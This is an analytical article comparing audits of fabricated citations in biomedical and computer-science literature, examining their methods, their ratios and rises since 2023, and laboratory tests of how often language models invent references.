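Subscription articles could have a higher or lower rate of fabricated citations than the open-access articles in the audit. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the fabrications were concentrated "disproportionately among large open access journals and publishers", and he linked this to paper mills and less rigorous peer review. If he is right, the rate across all biomedical papers may be lower than the audit's. A commenter objected that the pattern was unsurprising because the team had examined only open-access articles. The audit allows comparisons among open-access publishers,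 but a comparison with subscription journals would require a sample of paywalled papers.

### What the team would need to publish

Flemyng's complaint about missing details of method applies to most of these uncertainties. İlter's re-audit provides a fuller account. İlter reports how many references remained after each stage, from the 9,281 in the source files to the 326 that needed individual judgement and the 13 fabrications. İlter also archived the code, the databases' replies, the outcome for every reference and the reason for each verdict, and acknowledges that no second person checked the verdicts independently. This kind of openness helped expose the error in the first version, because İlter could trace most of the supposed phantoms to entries in the papers' own reference lists. Some of that version's other figures could not be reproduced from the archived data.

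Others could judge how strict the Lancet audit's screening was if they had the similarity threshold, the number of references each filter removed, and the language model's name and prompt. With the 500 validation entries, an explanation of how the team chose them, and the rate at which reviewers disagreed, they could also judge how far to trust the 91%.

Readers also need to know how the system handled searches when a database did not respond. İlter's program recorded those references as "not checked", separately from "not found", which was useful because one index blocked all its automated queries. Google Scholar also blocks bots. If the audit's program treated a blocked search as an empty one, some real papers that only Google Scholar lists could have been counted among the 4,046.

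The most useful thing the team could release would be the list of flagged references, with the PMID attached to each. Other researchers could then look for the cited papers, remove the false alarms and check how the team got its numbers. The team would have to label the list clearly as unconfirmed, because at 91% precision it would include about 360 genuine references.

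## Measuring the rise since 2023

The audit can undercount fabricated references and still measure their growth correctly if it misses the same share each year. For example, if it caught one in seven in both 2023 and 2025, both counts would be too low by the same factor, and their ratio would still be correct. The reported rise of more than twelvefold could therefore be more reliable than the total of 4,046. However, the size of the rise depends on which figures are compared, and much of the press coverage puts "twelvefold" next to figures that don't produce it.

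### Two rates, four ratios

The audit has a reference rate, which is the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, and an affected share, which is the proportion of papers with at least one. A paper with 18 fabricated references adds 18 to the count behind the reference rate but only one to the count behind the affected share. HealthDay gives these figures:

| Period | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | Papers with at least one |
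|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 4 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025, whole year | – | 1 in 458 |
| 2025, last quarter | 51.3 | – |
| 2026, first seven weeks | 56.9 | 1 in 277 |

Four comparisons with 2023 are possible:

- Reference rate to the last quarter of 2025: 51.3 ÷ 4 = 12.8
- Reference rate to early 2026: 56.9 ÷ 4 = 14.2
- Affected share to 2025 as a whole: 2,828 ÷ 458 = 6.2
- Affected share to early 2026: 2,828 ÷ 277 = 10.2

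The "more than twelvefold" rise, which CIDRAP dates "from 2023 through 2025", is consistent with the 12.8 figure. That figure compares the last three months of 2025, at the end of a steep rise, with the average for all of 2023. It fairly describes how much worse the problem had become by the end of 2025, but it overstates the difference between the two full years.

The published accounts don't give a rate of fabricated references for the whole of 2025, but the totals allow a rough upper limit. If the archive added papers at a steady pace of about 790,000 a year, about 315 of the 4,046 fabricated references were in papers from 2023 and about 600 in papers from early 2026, which leaves about 3,130 for 2024 and 2025 together. If the 2024 rate was at least as high as the 2023 rate, at most about 2,810 of those belong to 2025. That is 36 per 10,000 papers, so the rate rose at most about ninefold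 from 2023 to 2025.

The rate of fabricated references grew faster than the share of papers containing them because the average number per affected paper also rose. Dividing the rate by the share gives about 1.1 fabricated references per affected paper in 2023 and 1.6 in early 2026.

Retraction Watch opens its report with a twelvefold increase "in two years", then gives the shares of affected papers as one in 277, one in 458 and one in 2,828. The increase from the lowest share is about sixfold to one in 458 and tenfold to one in 277. ThePrint likewise gives only the shares before quoting Topaz on the "more than 12-fold increase". 林 (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, an interview with The Lancet's deputy editor Sabine Kleinert, states that the proportion of papers with fabricated references rose more than twelvefold, which none of the published shares supports. Badalova and Mayr avoid the problem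 by listing the shares without a multiple.

Some news reports also misstate the totals. CBS News says that more than 4,000 papers contained fake citations, but the actual number was 2,810, and the same article later says "nearly 3,000". Retraction Watch gives the number of fabricated references as 4,406, mistakenly swapping two digits.

Over the whole period, the audit's figures work out to 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, with 11.4 papers per 10,000, or one in 880, containing at least one. The rates for review articles and other papers, 16.7 and 10.6 per 10,000, are not clearly labeled, but they must be shares of affected papers, because they could average 16.4 only if nearly every paper were a review.

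### The monthly curve

Columbia Nursing reproduces the letter's graph of the monthly reference rate. The rate stays near four throughout 2023 and starts rising sharply in mid-2024. The team links this timing to the spread of language models and the time papers take to be published.

The flat stretch is stronger evidence than it may look because the monthly counts were small. Assuming a steady intake of papers, each month of 2023 had about 66,000 papers and 26 fabricated references, so chance alone would move the monthly rate between roughly three and five per 10,000 papers. One paper with 18 fabricated references would have raised it by almost three. By late 2025, a month had about 340 fabricated references, and one such paper would have changed the rate by only 5%.

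The last point has an open symbol because it covers 1 January to 18 February 2026 instead of a calendar month. The short period doesn't in itself lower the rate, since it has fewer papers as well as fewer fabrications. But the data omit papers from those weeks that reached the archive later, which may come from different journals than the papers included. The point also rests on only about 380 affected papers. Because fabrications come in clusters, the rate varies more than the number of references suggests, so the rise from 51.3 to 56.9 could be due to chance.

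Extending the curve would be risky. The rate rose from 4 to 51.3 between mid-2024 and the last quarter of 2025, which is equivalent to doubling about every four and a half months. At that pace it would have reached about 73 by late January 2026, well above the 56.9 the team measured. One incomplete data point is weak evidence of a slowdown, but it does not support a forecast of continued doubling.

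### What a low starting rate does to the ratio

The estimated rise depends heavily on how the starting rate of "about four" fabricated references per 10,000 papers was rounded. The exact rate can't be below 3.54, because one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rise to late 2025 would be 14.5-fold from a starting rate of 3.54, but 11.7-fold from 4.4.

How dramatic an increase sounds also depends on the starting rate. The rate of fabricated references rose by 47.3 per 10,000 papers. The same rise from a starting rate of 20 would have been a 3.4-fold increase, though it would have added just as many fabricated references to the literature. Even after the share of affected papers rose tenfold, the audit detected no fabricated references in 276 out of 277 papers.

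False alarms make the starting rate less certain still. Unlike missed fabrications, they do not cancel out when one rate is divided by another. Suppose the system wrongly flags the same number of genuine references per 10,000 papers every year, and call that number f. The real growth is then

growth = (51.3 − f) ÷ (4 − f)

Subtracting f hardly changes the top of the fraction but takes a large part off the bottom.

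| False alarms per 10,000 papers | Real rate in 2023 | Real rate in late 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 51.3 | 12.8-fold |
| 1 | 3.0 | 50.3 | 16.8-fold |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 49.8 | 19.9-fold |
| 3 | 1.0 | 48.3 | 48.3-fold |

The row for 1.5 is closest to the audit's own precision, since the estimated 360 false alarms come to 1.5 per 10,000 papers if they were spread evenly. On that assumption, the real rise was about twentyfold, and the team's figure is too low. As f approaches four, the multiple grows without limit because the real 2023 rate, which is the divisor, approaches zero. The absolute increase is more reliable because it is 47.3 in every row.

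The ratio would stay at 12.8 if false alarms made up 9% of the flags in every period. But they may have become more common, for instance because the archive took in more journals whose references are hard to match, in which case part of the rise would be an artefact. Even if all 360 or so false alarms had fallen in the last quarter of 2025, the real rate for that quarter would still be about 33 per 10,000, eight times the 2023 figure.

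Longer reference lists could also raise the rate per paper, since each extra reference is another chance for a false one. But the lists would have to be about twelve times as long to explain the whole rise. The trend remains despite both objections, but they are reasons not to treat "twelvefold" as a precise measurement.

### How the fabrications are spread across papers

Of the 2,810 affected papers, 2,564 (91%) had one or two fabricated references and 246 had three or more. CIDRAP misreports these figures, giving 2,564 as the number of affected papers and 91% as the share of those papers that had one or two.

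These totals also put limits on figures the coverage doesn't report. The 246 papers with three or more fabricated references must contain at least 753 of them, with three each in 245 papers and 18 in the worst. They can't contain more than 1,482, because each of the other papers has at least one. So 9% of the affected papers contain between 19% and 37% of the fabricated references. The totals also imply that at least 1,835 papers, or 65% of those affected, had exactly one.

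Even at one or two per affected paper, the fabricated references are far more clustered than chance would produce. If someone distributed 4,046 fabricated references at random over 2.47 million papers, only about three papers would receive two or more, and almost certainly none would receive three. The audit found 246 with at least three. A paper with one fabricated reference is far more likely than other papers to have another, as one would expect if the cause is how somebody prepared the whole manuscript. Some of the clustering could come from parsing faults, which can spoil several entries in the same list, but the reviewers confirmed too many of the flags they checked for such faults to be the main reason.

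The 2025 article on urinary-diversion surgery is the extreme case, with 18 of its 30 checked references (60%) fabricated. Only references with a PMID were checked, so the article's full list may be longer. At the audit's average rate of one fabrication in 24,000 references, a list of 30 would have about a 1 in 800 chance of containing any.

Counting fabricated references paper by paper can also hide a pattern across an author's work. CIDRAP reports that two people were the core co-authors of 11 papers published in one surgical journal in 2025. The papers covered subjects as different as gene-editing diagnostics, AI-guided nanovaccines and gut-microbiome biomarkers, and contained 15 fabricated references in total. If each paper had at least one, then at least nine of the 11 belong to the group with one or two. Topaz told ThePrint that many papers in that group "are likely honest mistakes by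 authors who used AI tools without verifying the output". He may well be right, but a low count in a single paper is weak evidence of an honest mistake, so an editor would also need to look at the authors' other papers.

### Differences between publishers

According to Retraction Watch, the team reports on the project's website that one publisher's fabrication rate was over fourteen times that of the most selective journals the team covered. The website does not name the publishers with the highest rates, and Topaz declined to give Retraction Watch their individual figures. He said a raw comparison "would be misleading without adjusting for the volume and type of papers" each publisher has in PubMed.

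A small publisher's rate can depend on a single article. A publisher with 1,000 papers in the audit, one of them the urinary-diversion article, would have at least 180 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, 11 times the overall average. Choosing the worst of many publishers for the headline figure makes it more likely that the figure reflects one such article. Reviews also have a higher rate than other articles, so a publisher that specialises in them would look worse than others even if its checks were equally good.

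Timing could also distort the comparison. A publisher that expanded rapidly in 2025, when rates were high everywhere, could look worse than one that shrank after 2023 and published most of its papers when rates were low. Comparing the two over the same months would remove the effect of timing.

Topaz's objection to a ranking by name applies equally to the fourteenfold figure if that figure is a raw ratio. Accounts of the website do not mention any adjustment or explain how the team decided which journals were the most selective. Large differences between publishers are plausible because the fabrications are spread so unevenly across papers. But without publishers' names, authors and readers cannot use the ratio to choose or judge a journal, and the publisher concerned cannot dispute it.

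## Comparing the count with other audits

Several other teams have looked for references to nonexistent papers, and most report higher rates than the Lancet audit. The closest comparison is the audit by Zhao and colleagues, which also used papers from PubMed Central. It came out in May 2026, the same month as the Lancet letter, and was led by researchers at Cornell University, including Paul Ginsparg, founder of the preprint server arXiv.

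### Counting the excess over 2022

The Cornell-led team examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints, which are shared before peer review, from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The team also took a random 10% of the PubMed Central articles published from 2020 to 2025, excluding preprints to limit this sample to peer-reviewed journals.

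The program searched for each reference by its title, first in OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, another free catalogue of papers, and later in Google Scholar. It classed a reference as unmatched if every search failed. References without a PMID were included, but the 18.2% without a title were excluded, mostly in fields where authors customarily omit titles.

The matching rules are lenient. Under one of them, two titles match if turning one into the other takes character insertions and deletions totaling at most a tenth of their combined length. For example, changing "length" to "quality" in the made-up title "Melatonin and sleep length in night-shift nurses" takes nine insertions and deletions. The two titles have 97 characters in total, so the ratio is 0.093 and they match. An invented title that differs from a real one by a single word can therefore pass as real.

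An unmatched reference may still be genuine, so Zhao and colleagues did not try to judge each one. They estimated how far the unmatched rate had risen above its level in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, with a regression of this form:

unmatched (1 or 0) = constant + excess for the month + usual level for the cited journal + chance

The method has to account for the cited journal's usual unmatched rate because databases cover some journals badly. If authors began citing those journals more often, the overall unmatched rate would rise without any fabrication. Suppose 10 references in 10,000 were unmatched in November 2022 and 37 in 10,000 in August 2025, with the same mix of journals. The excess is 27, or 0.27% of references. The method implies that about 27 of the 37 are fabricated, but it can't identify which ones.

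The team's estimates for August 2025 were as follows.

| Collection | Papers examined | References | Excess rate | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

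Badalova and Mayr list these as the rates for 2025, but the figures cover a single month, late in a steep rise, so the average for the year was lower.

Dividing the last column by the excess rate gives the number of references behind each estimate. For PubMed Central this is about 3 million, so the 8,140 must be an estimate for the whole archive, scaled up from the sample. For SSRN it is about 40,000, roughly a tenth of SSRN's monthly average, so the 1.91% rate is based on a small and possibly unusual part of the collection.

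The team estimated the full-year figure by fitting an exponential curve to the monthly numbers and projecting it to December. This gave a total of 146,932 for the four collections. The projection adds some uncertainty, but even if the monthly numbers had stopped growing in August, the last four months would have added about 51,000.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the problem is confined to obscure journals. They sorted the journals in PubMed Central into ten groups by "hit rate", the share of a journal's papers that reach the top tenth of citations for their field and year. The rate of fabricated references was markedly higher in the lowest group than in the others, and markedly lower in the highest. In the groups between, it ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no steady trend. This pattern is compatible with the fourteenfold difference on the Lancet team's website, which compares one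 extreme publisher with the most selective journals. But it suggests that a journal's citation record is a poor guide to its rate of fabricated references unless the journal is near the top or the bottom.

### Why the two estimates for PubMed Central differ

The Lancet audit's rate for the last quarter of 2025 was 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, as Tay also reports. The audit checked about 39.3 references per paper (97.1 million divided by 2.47 million papers), so the rate per checked reference was

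51.3 ÷ (10,000 × 39.3) = 0.00013, or 0.013%

The Cornell-led estimate of 0.27% is about 20 times the Lancet audit's rate. Its 8,140 fabricated references for one month are twice the Lancet audit's total for more than three years.

Differences between the papers sampled account for little of the gap, since both teams used the archive's Open Access subset. Comparing the same month would widen the gap, because the 0.27% is for August and the Lancet audit's 0.013% is for October to December. If the Lancet rate doubled every four and a half months, as it did on average from mid-2024, it would have been about 0.008% in August, and the gap for that month would be more than thirtyfold.

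The PMID requirement probably explains the largest part of the gap. It lowers the Lancet rate because fabricated references are less likely than genuine ones to have a PMID. In the earlier illustration, 20% of fabricated references had a PMID and the system caught 70% of those, which would make the count about seven times too low. At the same 70% detection rate, the requirement would explain the whole August gap only if about 4% of fabricated references had a PMID. A share that low is possible, but nobody has measured it.

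Matching by title also catches real papers cited with distorted titles, which the Lancet method tends to clear. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in Nature, describes one case. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, learned from Google Scholar that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but the reference gave the journal as Nature, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors called it "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion", and the dental journal later corrected the reference to cite the preprint.

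The Cornell-led method would count a reference to a real paper as fabricated if the title had changed enough. The Lancet audit could miss the same reference, either because it had no PMID or because the language model classified the title as informal. Distorted titles therefore raise the Cornell-led rate relative to the Lancet rate. Whether these references should count as fabricated depends partly on the definition, since the cited paper exists but no publication has the printed title.

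Lenient matching, by contrast, lowers the Cornell-led estimate because some invented titles pass by resembling real ones. For PubMed Central, the team also ignored references to any journal or other venue that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. This rule removes genuine articles in little-known foreign-language journals, but it also lowers the estimate by removing fabricated references that name an invented journal.

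Counting an excess removes errors that stay constant, but the estimate still includes anything besides fabrication that makes references harder to match after 2022. Newly published work may have this effect. Papers from August 2025 cite articles from earlier that year, some of which the databases may not have added when the team searched, whereas they have had years to add the articles cited in 2022. This would raise the Cornell-led rate, though the final search in Google Scholar should limit the effect. The Lancet audit judges references one by one, so its count includes false positives, but at 91% precision these raise its rate by only about a tenth.

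Real references that went unmatched in the databases cannot account for most of the gap. Eight students working for Zhao and colleagues searched the internet, without using language models, for 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from July to September 2025. In every collection, the share they judged fabricated was within the margin of error of the regression's estimate, about ten percentage points either way for 100 references. If 19 out of every 20 references in the excess were real, the students should have found nearly all of them. They could have missed some obscure papers, but probably not that many.

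These differences suggest that the Cornell-led study's figure is closer to the true rate in PubMed Central. But its method can't identify individual affected articles, so an editor who wants to correct the literature needs a list like the one the Lancet team compiled.

### Nature's sample of 4,000 publications

Naddaf and Quill also report an analysis that Nature's news team carried out with Grounded AI, a British company that sells reference-checking software to publishers. The analysis covered more than 4,000 journal papers, book chapters and conference papers from 2025. The company's software ranked them by risk, based on how many serious faults their references had and how closely those faults resembled the ones in 20,000 papers generated with two AI models. Journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. They followed the link or DOI, searched the web and looked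 through the archives of the journal named in the reference.

Of the 100 publications, 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. The suspect references in another 22 were genuine, and the journalists could not reach a conclusion about the remaining 13. Applying the rate of 65 in 4,000 (1.6%) to the roughly 7 million scholarly publications from 2025 gives the feature's estimate of more than 110,000 affected publications.

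Grounded AI drew a random sample from Crossref and from Europe PMC, a repository of open-access biomedical articles. It took equal numbers each month from five publishers (Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley), which gives a small publisher as much weight as a large one. The calculation also extends the result to thousands of publishers that were excluded from the sample. Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science thinks the true number is almost certainly higher, because large publishers have more resources for checking references.

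The same Wilson formula as before gives a range of about 89,000 to 145,000, which accounts only for sampling error. Other uncertainties are harder to express as a range. The software rated several hundred more publications as having some risk of fabricated references, but nobody checked those by hand, so 65 is a minimum, though only for the sample.

Grounded AI has a commercial interest in a high count. The manual check limits how much that interest could affect the result, because Nature's journalists made the final decisions and a poor ranking by the software would have lowered the count. However, the company still chose the sample.

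Nature's result is about seven times the Lancet audit's share for 2025, which was one paper in 458. Nature's sample covers all subjects, and its references did not need a PMID. Each of the five publishers had more than five publications with references that the journalists could not validate, and the analysis found no clear difference between publishers. Like the result for journal impact, this makes it unlikely that the problem is confined to a few careless publishers.

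### Counts from computer science

Several teams have audited whole years of conference proceedings in computer science, where much of the field's work is published. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covered the 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing, in 2024 and 2025. The team extracted about 742,000 references from the PDFs and kept those that mentioned arXiv or a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They then manually checked references whose titles had a similarity score below 0.9 against every database record, stopping at the first fabricated reference in each paper.

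The team confirmed fabricated references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% to 2.59%, and at EMNLP in late 2025 it was 3.7%. These are minimum figures, because the team didn't check references to other journals and conferences. But its definition of fabrication was wider than the Lancet audit's. Even when the team found a similar paper, it counted a reference as fabricated if at least two details, such as the authors and page numbers, matched no reliable source.

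The manual check was essential because nine out of ten of the 2,950 papers flagged by the program had no confirmed fabrication. A paper with one flagged reference had a 5% chance of containing a confirmed fabrication. The chance rose to 61% with four flagged references, and all ten papers with nine or more contained at least one fabrication. Parsing faults and misprints seldom cause that many references in one list to be flagged.

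*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports a higher share at other conferences. It describes running a program called RefChecker, which the three researchers built, on accepted papers from three machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and from USENIX Security. The program looks up each reference in several databases and searches the web for those it can't find. It counts nonexistent works and references with substantially wrong author lists, but not those with only a wrong year or venue. In 2025, about one paper in 20 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two references that were probably fabricated. Probable fabrications usually made up less than 1% of references.

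Another check of the same NeurIPS papers gave a much lower number. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), which compares programs for verifying references, the company GPTZero found fabricated references in 53 of the 4,841 accepted papers. The conference study's figure of one in 20 would be about 240 papers, even though it counts only those with two or more fabricated references. That study's wider definition probably explains part of the difference, since it includes real papers cited with the wrong authors. False alarms may also explain some of it. RefChecker flagged about half of the genuine references in the test by Badalova and Mayr, although the settings may have differed from those in the conference study. GPTZero could also have missed many cases.

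*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) examined 113,588 references in 5,225 computing education papers published since 2021. Automatic matching and a first round of manual coding left 464 candidates, of which 225 had a real title but doubtful authors and 239 had a title that a search failed to find. Repeated searches by hand confirmed 30 as fabricated, in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026.

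Only 13 of the 30 were wholly invented. The other 17 combined the title of a real paper with at least some false authors. One gave the correct DOI for a well-known article on AI code generation but credited it to three prominent researchers who had not written it. Neither the Lancet audit nor the Cornell-led one would have counted these 17, because both accept a reference once they find its title. If the proportion is similar in medicine, both audits miss more than half of what Denny and colleagues would call hallucinated references. That estimate is weak because it rests on 30 cases from one field.

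Computer science papers also allow a rough test of the excess method. İlter's re-audit of 50 arXiv survey papers found that 0.14% of the references were fabricated, compared with the Cornell-led estimate of 0.39% for arXiv as a whole. Eleven of İlter's 13 cases were in two papers, so another 50 papers could easily have given half or double the rate. Still, the excess may be two or three times too high. If it were three times too high in PubMed Central as well, the true rate there would be 0.09%, about seven times the Lancet rate. The PMID requirement and the fabricated references that the Lancet system missed could plausibly explain a gap of that size.

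### Where the audits agree

The table includes the conference audit by Xu and colleagues, whose 739 invalid references were in 604 papers.

| Audit | Design | Unit counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet audit | Compare the title with the PMID record, then search four databases | Fabricated references | January 2023 to February 2026 | 4,046 in 2,810 papers; 0.013% of checked references in late 2025 |
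| Zhao and colleagues | Search by title, then subtract the level before ChatGPT | Excess unmatched references | 2020 to August 2025, projected to December | 0.27% in PubMed Central in August 2025; 146,932 in four collections in 2025 |
| Naddaf and Quill | Rank a sample by software, then check the worst 100 by hand | Publications with at least one | 2025 | 65 of about 4,000 (1.6%) |
| Sakai and colleagues | Search by title, then check by hand | Papers with at least one | 2024 and 2025 | 295 of 17,842 (1.7%) |
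| Xu and colleagues | Search by title, then check by hand | Papers with at least one | 2020 to 2025 | 604 of 56,381 (1.1%) |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Search databases and the web by software | Papers with at least two | 2025 | About 1 in 20 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security |
| Denny and colleagues | Match titles and authors, then check by hand | Fabricated references, including real titles with false authors | 2021 to April 2026 | 30 in 14 papers |
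| İlter | Read source files, then check by hand | Fabricated references | September 2025 to January 2026 | 13 of 9,012 (0.14%) |

The percentages can't be used to rank fields, because the audits define fabrication differently and some count papers while others count references. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference is usually larger than the share of all references that are fabricated.

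Every audit that compares years found a recent increase. The Lancet and Cornell-led teams both found that the steep rise began in mid-2024, and their agreement is especially good evidence because their methods are prone to different errors. A change in how journals attach PMIDs could distort the Lancet curve but not the Cornell-led one, which is based on titles. Gaps in Semantic Scholar could affect only the Cornell-led curve, because the Lancet team did not use that database. Both teams used OpenAlex and Google Scholar, however, so their results are not fully independent.

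The larger audits also show that most affected papers contain only a few fabricated references. In the Lancet audit, 91% of affected papers had one or two. In PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. An editor who looks only for mostly fabricated reference lists will therefore miss most affected papers.

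The audits still give very different estimates of the size of the problem. The Lancet audit's figure of one in 277 open-access biomedical papers in early 2026 is best read as a minimum, and the true share is probably several times higher.

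## Testing how often language models invent references

An audit of published papers counts only the fabricated references that got past the authors, reviewers and editors. Researchers measure how often a language model invents references by asking it for some and looking each one up. The fabricated share ranges from almost none to 95% across these tests. Some of that variation comes from differences between models, but much of it comes from the prompts and from what each team counts as fabricated.

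Zhao and colleagues point out that these laboratory rates are probably an upper bound for published papers, because people catch some of the errors before publication. The rates don't show whether language models caused the rise in fabricated references in published papers.

### Writing a reference from memory

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, given the text so far, and then picks one. The probability of a whole reference is therefore a product, in which the vertical bar means "given":

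P(reference) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Each factor measures how well a token fits what comes before it. None of them measures whether the finished reference matches a publication.

A language model without a search tool can invent a plausible reference to a trial that nobody ran. If somebody asks for a trial of melatonin in shift workers, "Lindqvist" is a likely first author if that name often appeared near "melatonin" in the training text, and "Moreau" is then a likely second author. The title will probably mention melatonin and night shifts, and may end in "a multicentre trial", as many titles do. A sleep journal fits the title, and a recent year fits a request for current evidence.

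The model could also reply that it knows of no such trial, but training doesn't reliably favour that answer. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues that next-token prediction can reward a plausible completion over an admission of uncertainty.

The same process produces correct references to famous papers. A famous paper appears in thousands of reference lists in nearly the same words, so once the model has written the first author and a few words of the title, the correct next words are far more likely than any others. An obscure paper may appear only once or twice in the training text, so words from similar papers can be almost as likely as the correct ones.

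Several results fit this explanation. Algaba and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, generate 274,000 references for 10,000 papers. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, 40–50% of the references existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, sent identical prompts to ten models. Because a remembered reference tends to recur while an invented one changes with each random draw, titles that several models produce should be real more often. Titles that three or more models produced matched a real work 95.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% for titles that only one model produced.

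The DOI is usually the least reliable part of a reference written by a language model. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, found that when GPT-4o cited real papers, 37.8% of the DOIs it gave were wrong, but only 15.6% of the references had a wrong title. The words of a title help predict one another, whereas a DOI often ends in arbitrary digits. That article's own DOI ends in 80371, which nobody could work out from its subject, authors or date. A DOI also has to be exactly right, and a model that got each of those five digits right 90% of the time would get all five right only 59% of the time.

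GPT-4o also attached DOIs to 33 of the papers it had invented. Twenty-one of these DOIs led to real but unrelated articles, and 12 did not work. The Lancet audit detects the same kind of mismatch using PMIDs instead of DOIs. Since PMIDs are serial numbers, a made-up one should be even more likely to belong to a real record.

### How the prompt changes the result

The wording of the request strongly affects the results of these tests. When Naser asked the ten models questions without requesting references, none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. Chatbots can still add references unasked, as one did when it inserted a false reference while polishing Topaz's commentary. When a manuscript is already full of references, another one is a likely continuation of the text.

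In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) found more invalid or inconsistent references when citation requirements were stricter. They generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and checked the references automatically against Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. The result is what one would expect if a model must supply a set number of references after running out of those it can reproduce from its training data.

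In the same experiment, looser prompts led to fabricated references less often but to unsupported claims about the subject itself more often. Although both faults are called "hallucination", a low rate of fabricated references is therefore poor evidence that the rest of a text is true.

Asking for recent work also raises the rate of invented references. Zhao, Tang and Qian collected 17,443 citations from four models without search, using five types of prompt, and found that restricting the publication years reduced the share of real references the most. Naser compared requests for "recent and influential" references with requests for "seminal and foundational" ones. The hallucination rate was 74.1% for recent references and 55.0% for seminal ones, and all ten models did worse on recent references. Both figures are well above the 41.7% for all of Naser's citations, so they can describe only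 part of the data, and the difference between them is more informative than either figure alone.

New papers have had little time to be cited, and some were published after the model's training cutoff. This makes a doctor's request for the latest evidence one of the hardest for a model without search to answer.

### How the definition changes the result

After collecting the references, researchers have to decide which ones exist. Naser did this with a program that looked up 69,557 citations in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and scored the best match out of 100. The title was worth up to 60 points, based on the share of distinct words the two titles had in common. Matching authors earned up to 20 points and a matching year another 20. Naser counted any citation that scored below 80 as hallucinated.

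Lindqvist and Moreau's imaginary 2019 trial, "Melatonin and sleep length in night-shift nurses", shows how this scoring can fail. If a model gives the right authors and year but changes the title to "Melatonin and sleep patterns in night-shift nurses", which does not exist, the two titles still share six of their eight distinct words. That adds 45 points, and the reference passes as real with a total of 85. If the model instead shortens the true title to "Melatonin in night-shift nurses", the titles share four of seven distinct words and the total is only 74, so the program counts a findable paper as hallucinated.

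Naser repeated the calculation with a threshold of 65. The table gives the share of references classed as hallucinated for seven of the ten models and for all ten combined.

| Model | Threshold of 80 | Threshold of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
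| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All ten models | 41.7% | 17.4% |

The lower threshold probably gives more accurate rates. Naser had another model with web search check 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it judged 71 of them to be real. The strict rates, which Naser calls conservative, are more likely too high because they count so many real papers as hallucinated.

Only 6.0% of the references that failed the strict threshold, or about 2.5% of all the references the models produced, had no detectable resemblance to any indexed publication. Most of the others were distorted versions of real works. By the Lancet audit's definition, the rate would be between 2.5% and about 17%, depending on how many distorted titles a checker accepted as careless versions of real ones.

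Changing the threshold affects the models' ranking less than their rates. GPT-5-mini did best at both thresholds and much better than its predecessor, GPT-4o-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 at both, so newer models are not always better. In the two families where Naser could compare sizes, the larger model had the lower rate. These models are all fairly small or older, which matters for the comparison with the newest ones below.

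### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o

In one of the first tests on medical questions, Gravel and colleagues found that 41 of the 59 references ChatGPT supplied (69%) were fabricated. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics from many disciplines and checked the resulting 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantial errors.

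Chelli (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, gave models the harder task of finding the studies included in 11 systematic reviews of shoulder rotator-cuff disorders. The hallucination rate was 28.6% for GPT-4, 39.6% for GPT-3.5 and 91.4% for Google's Bard. A reference counted as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. A real title with the wrong first author and year would therefore count, unlike in the Lancet audit. Only 16 of GPT-4's 119 references appeared in the original reviews, so even most of its real references were not the ones requested.

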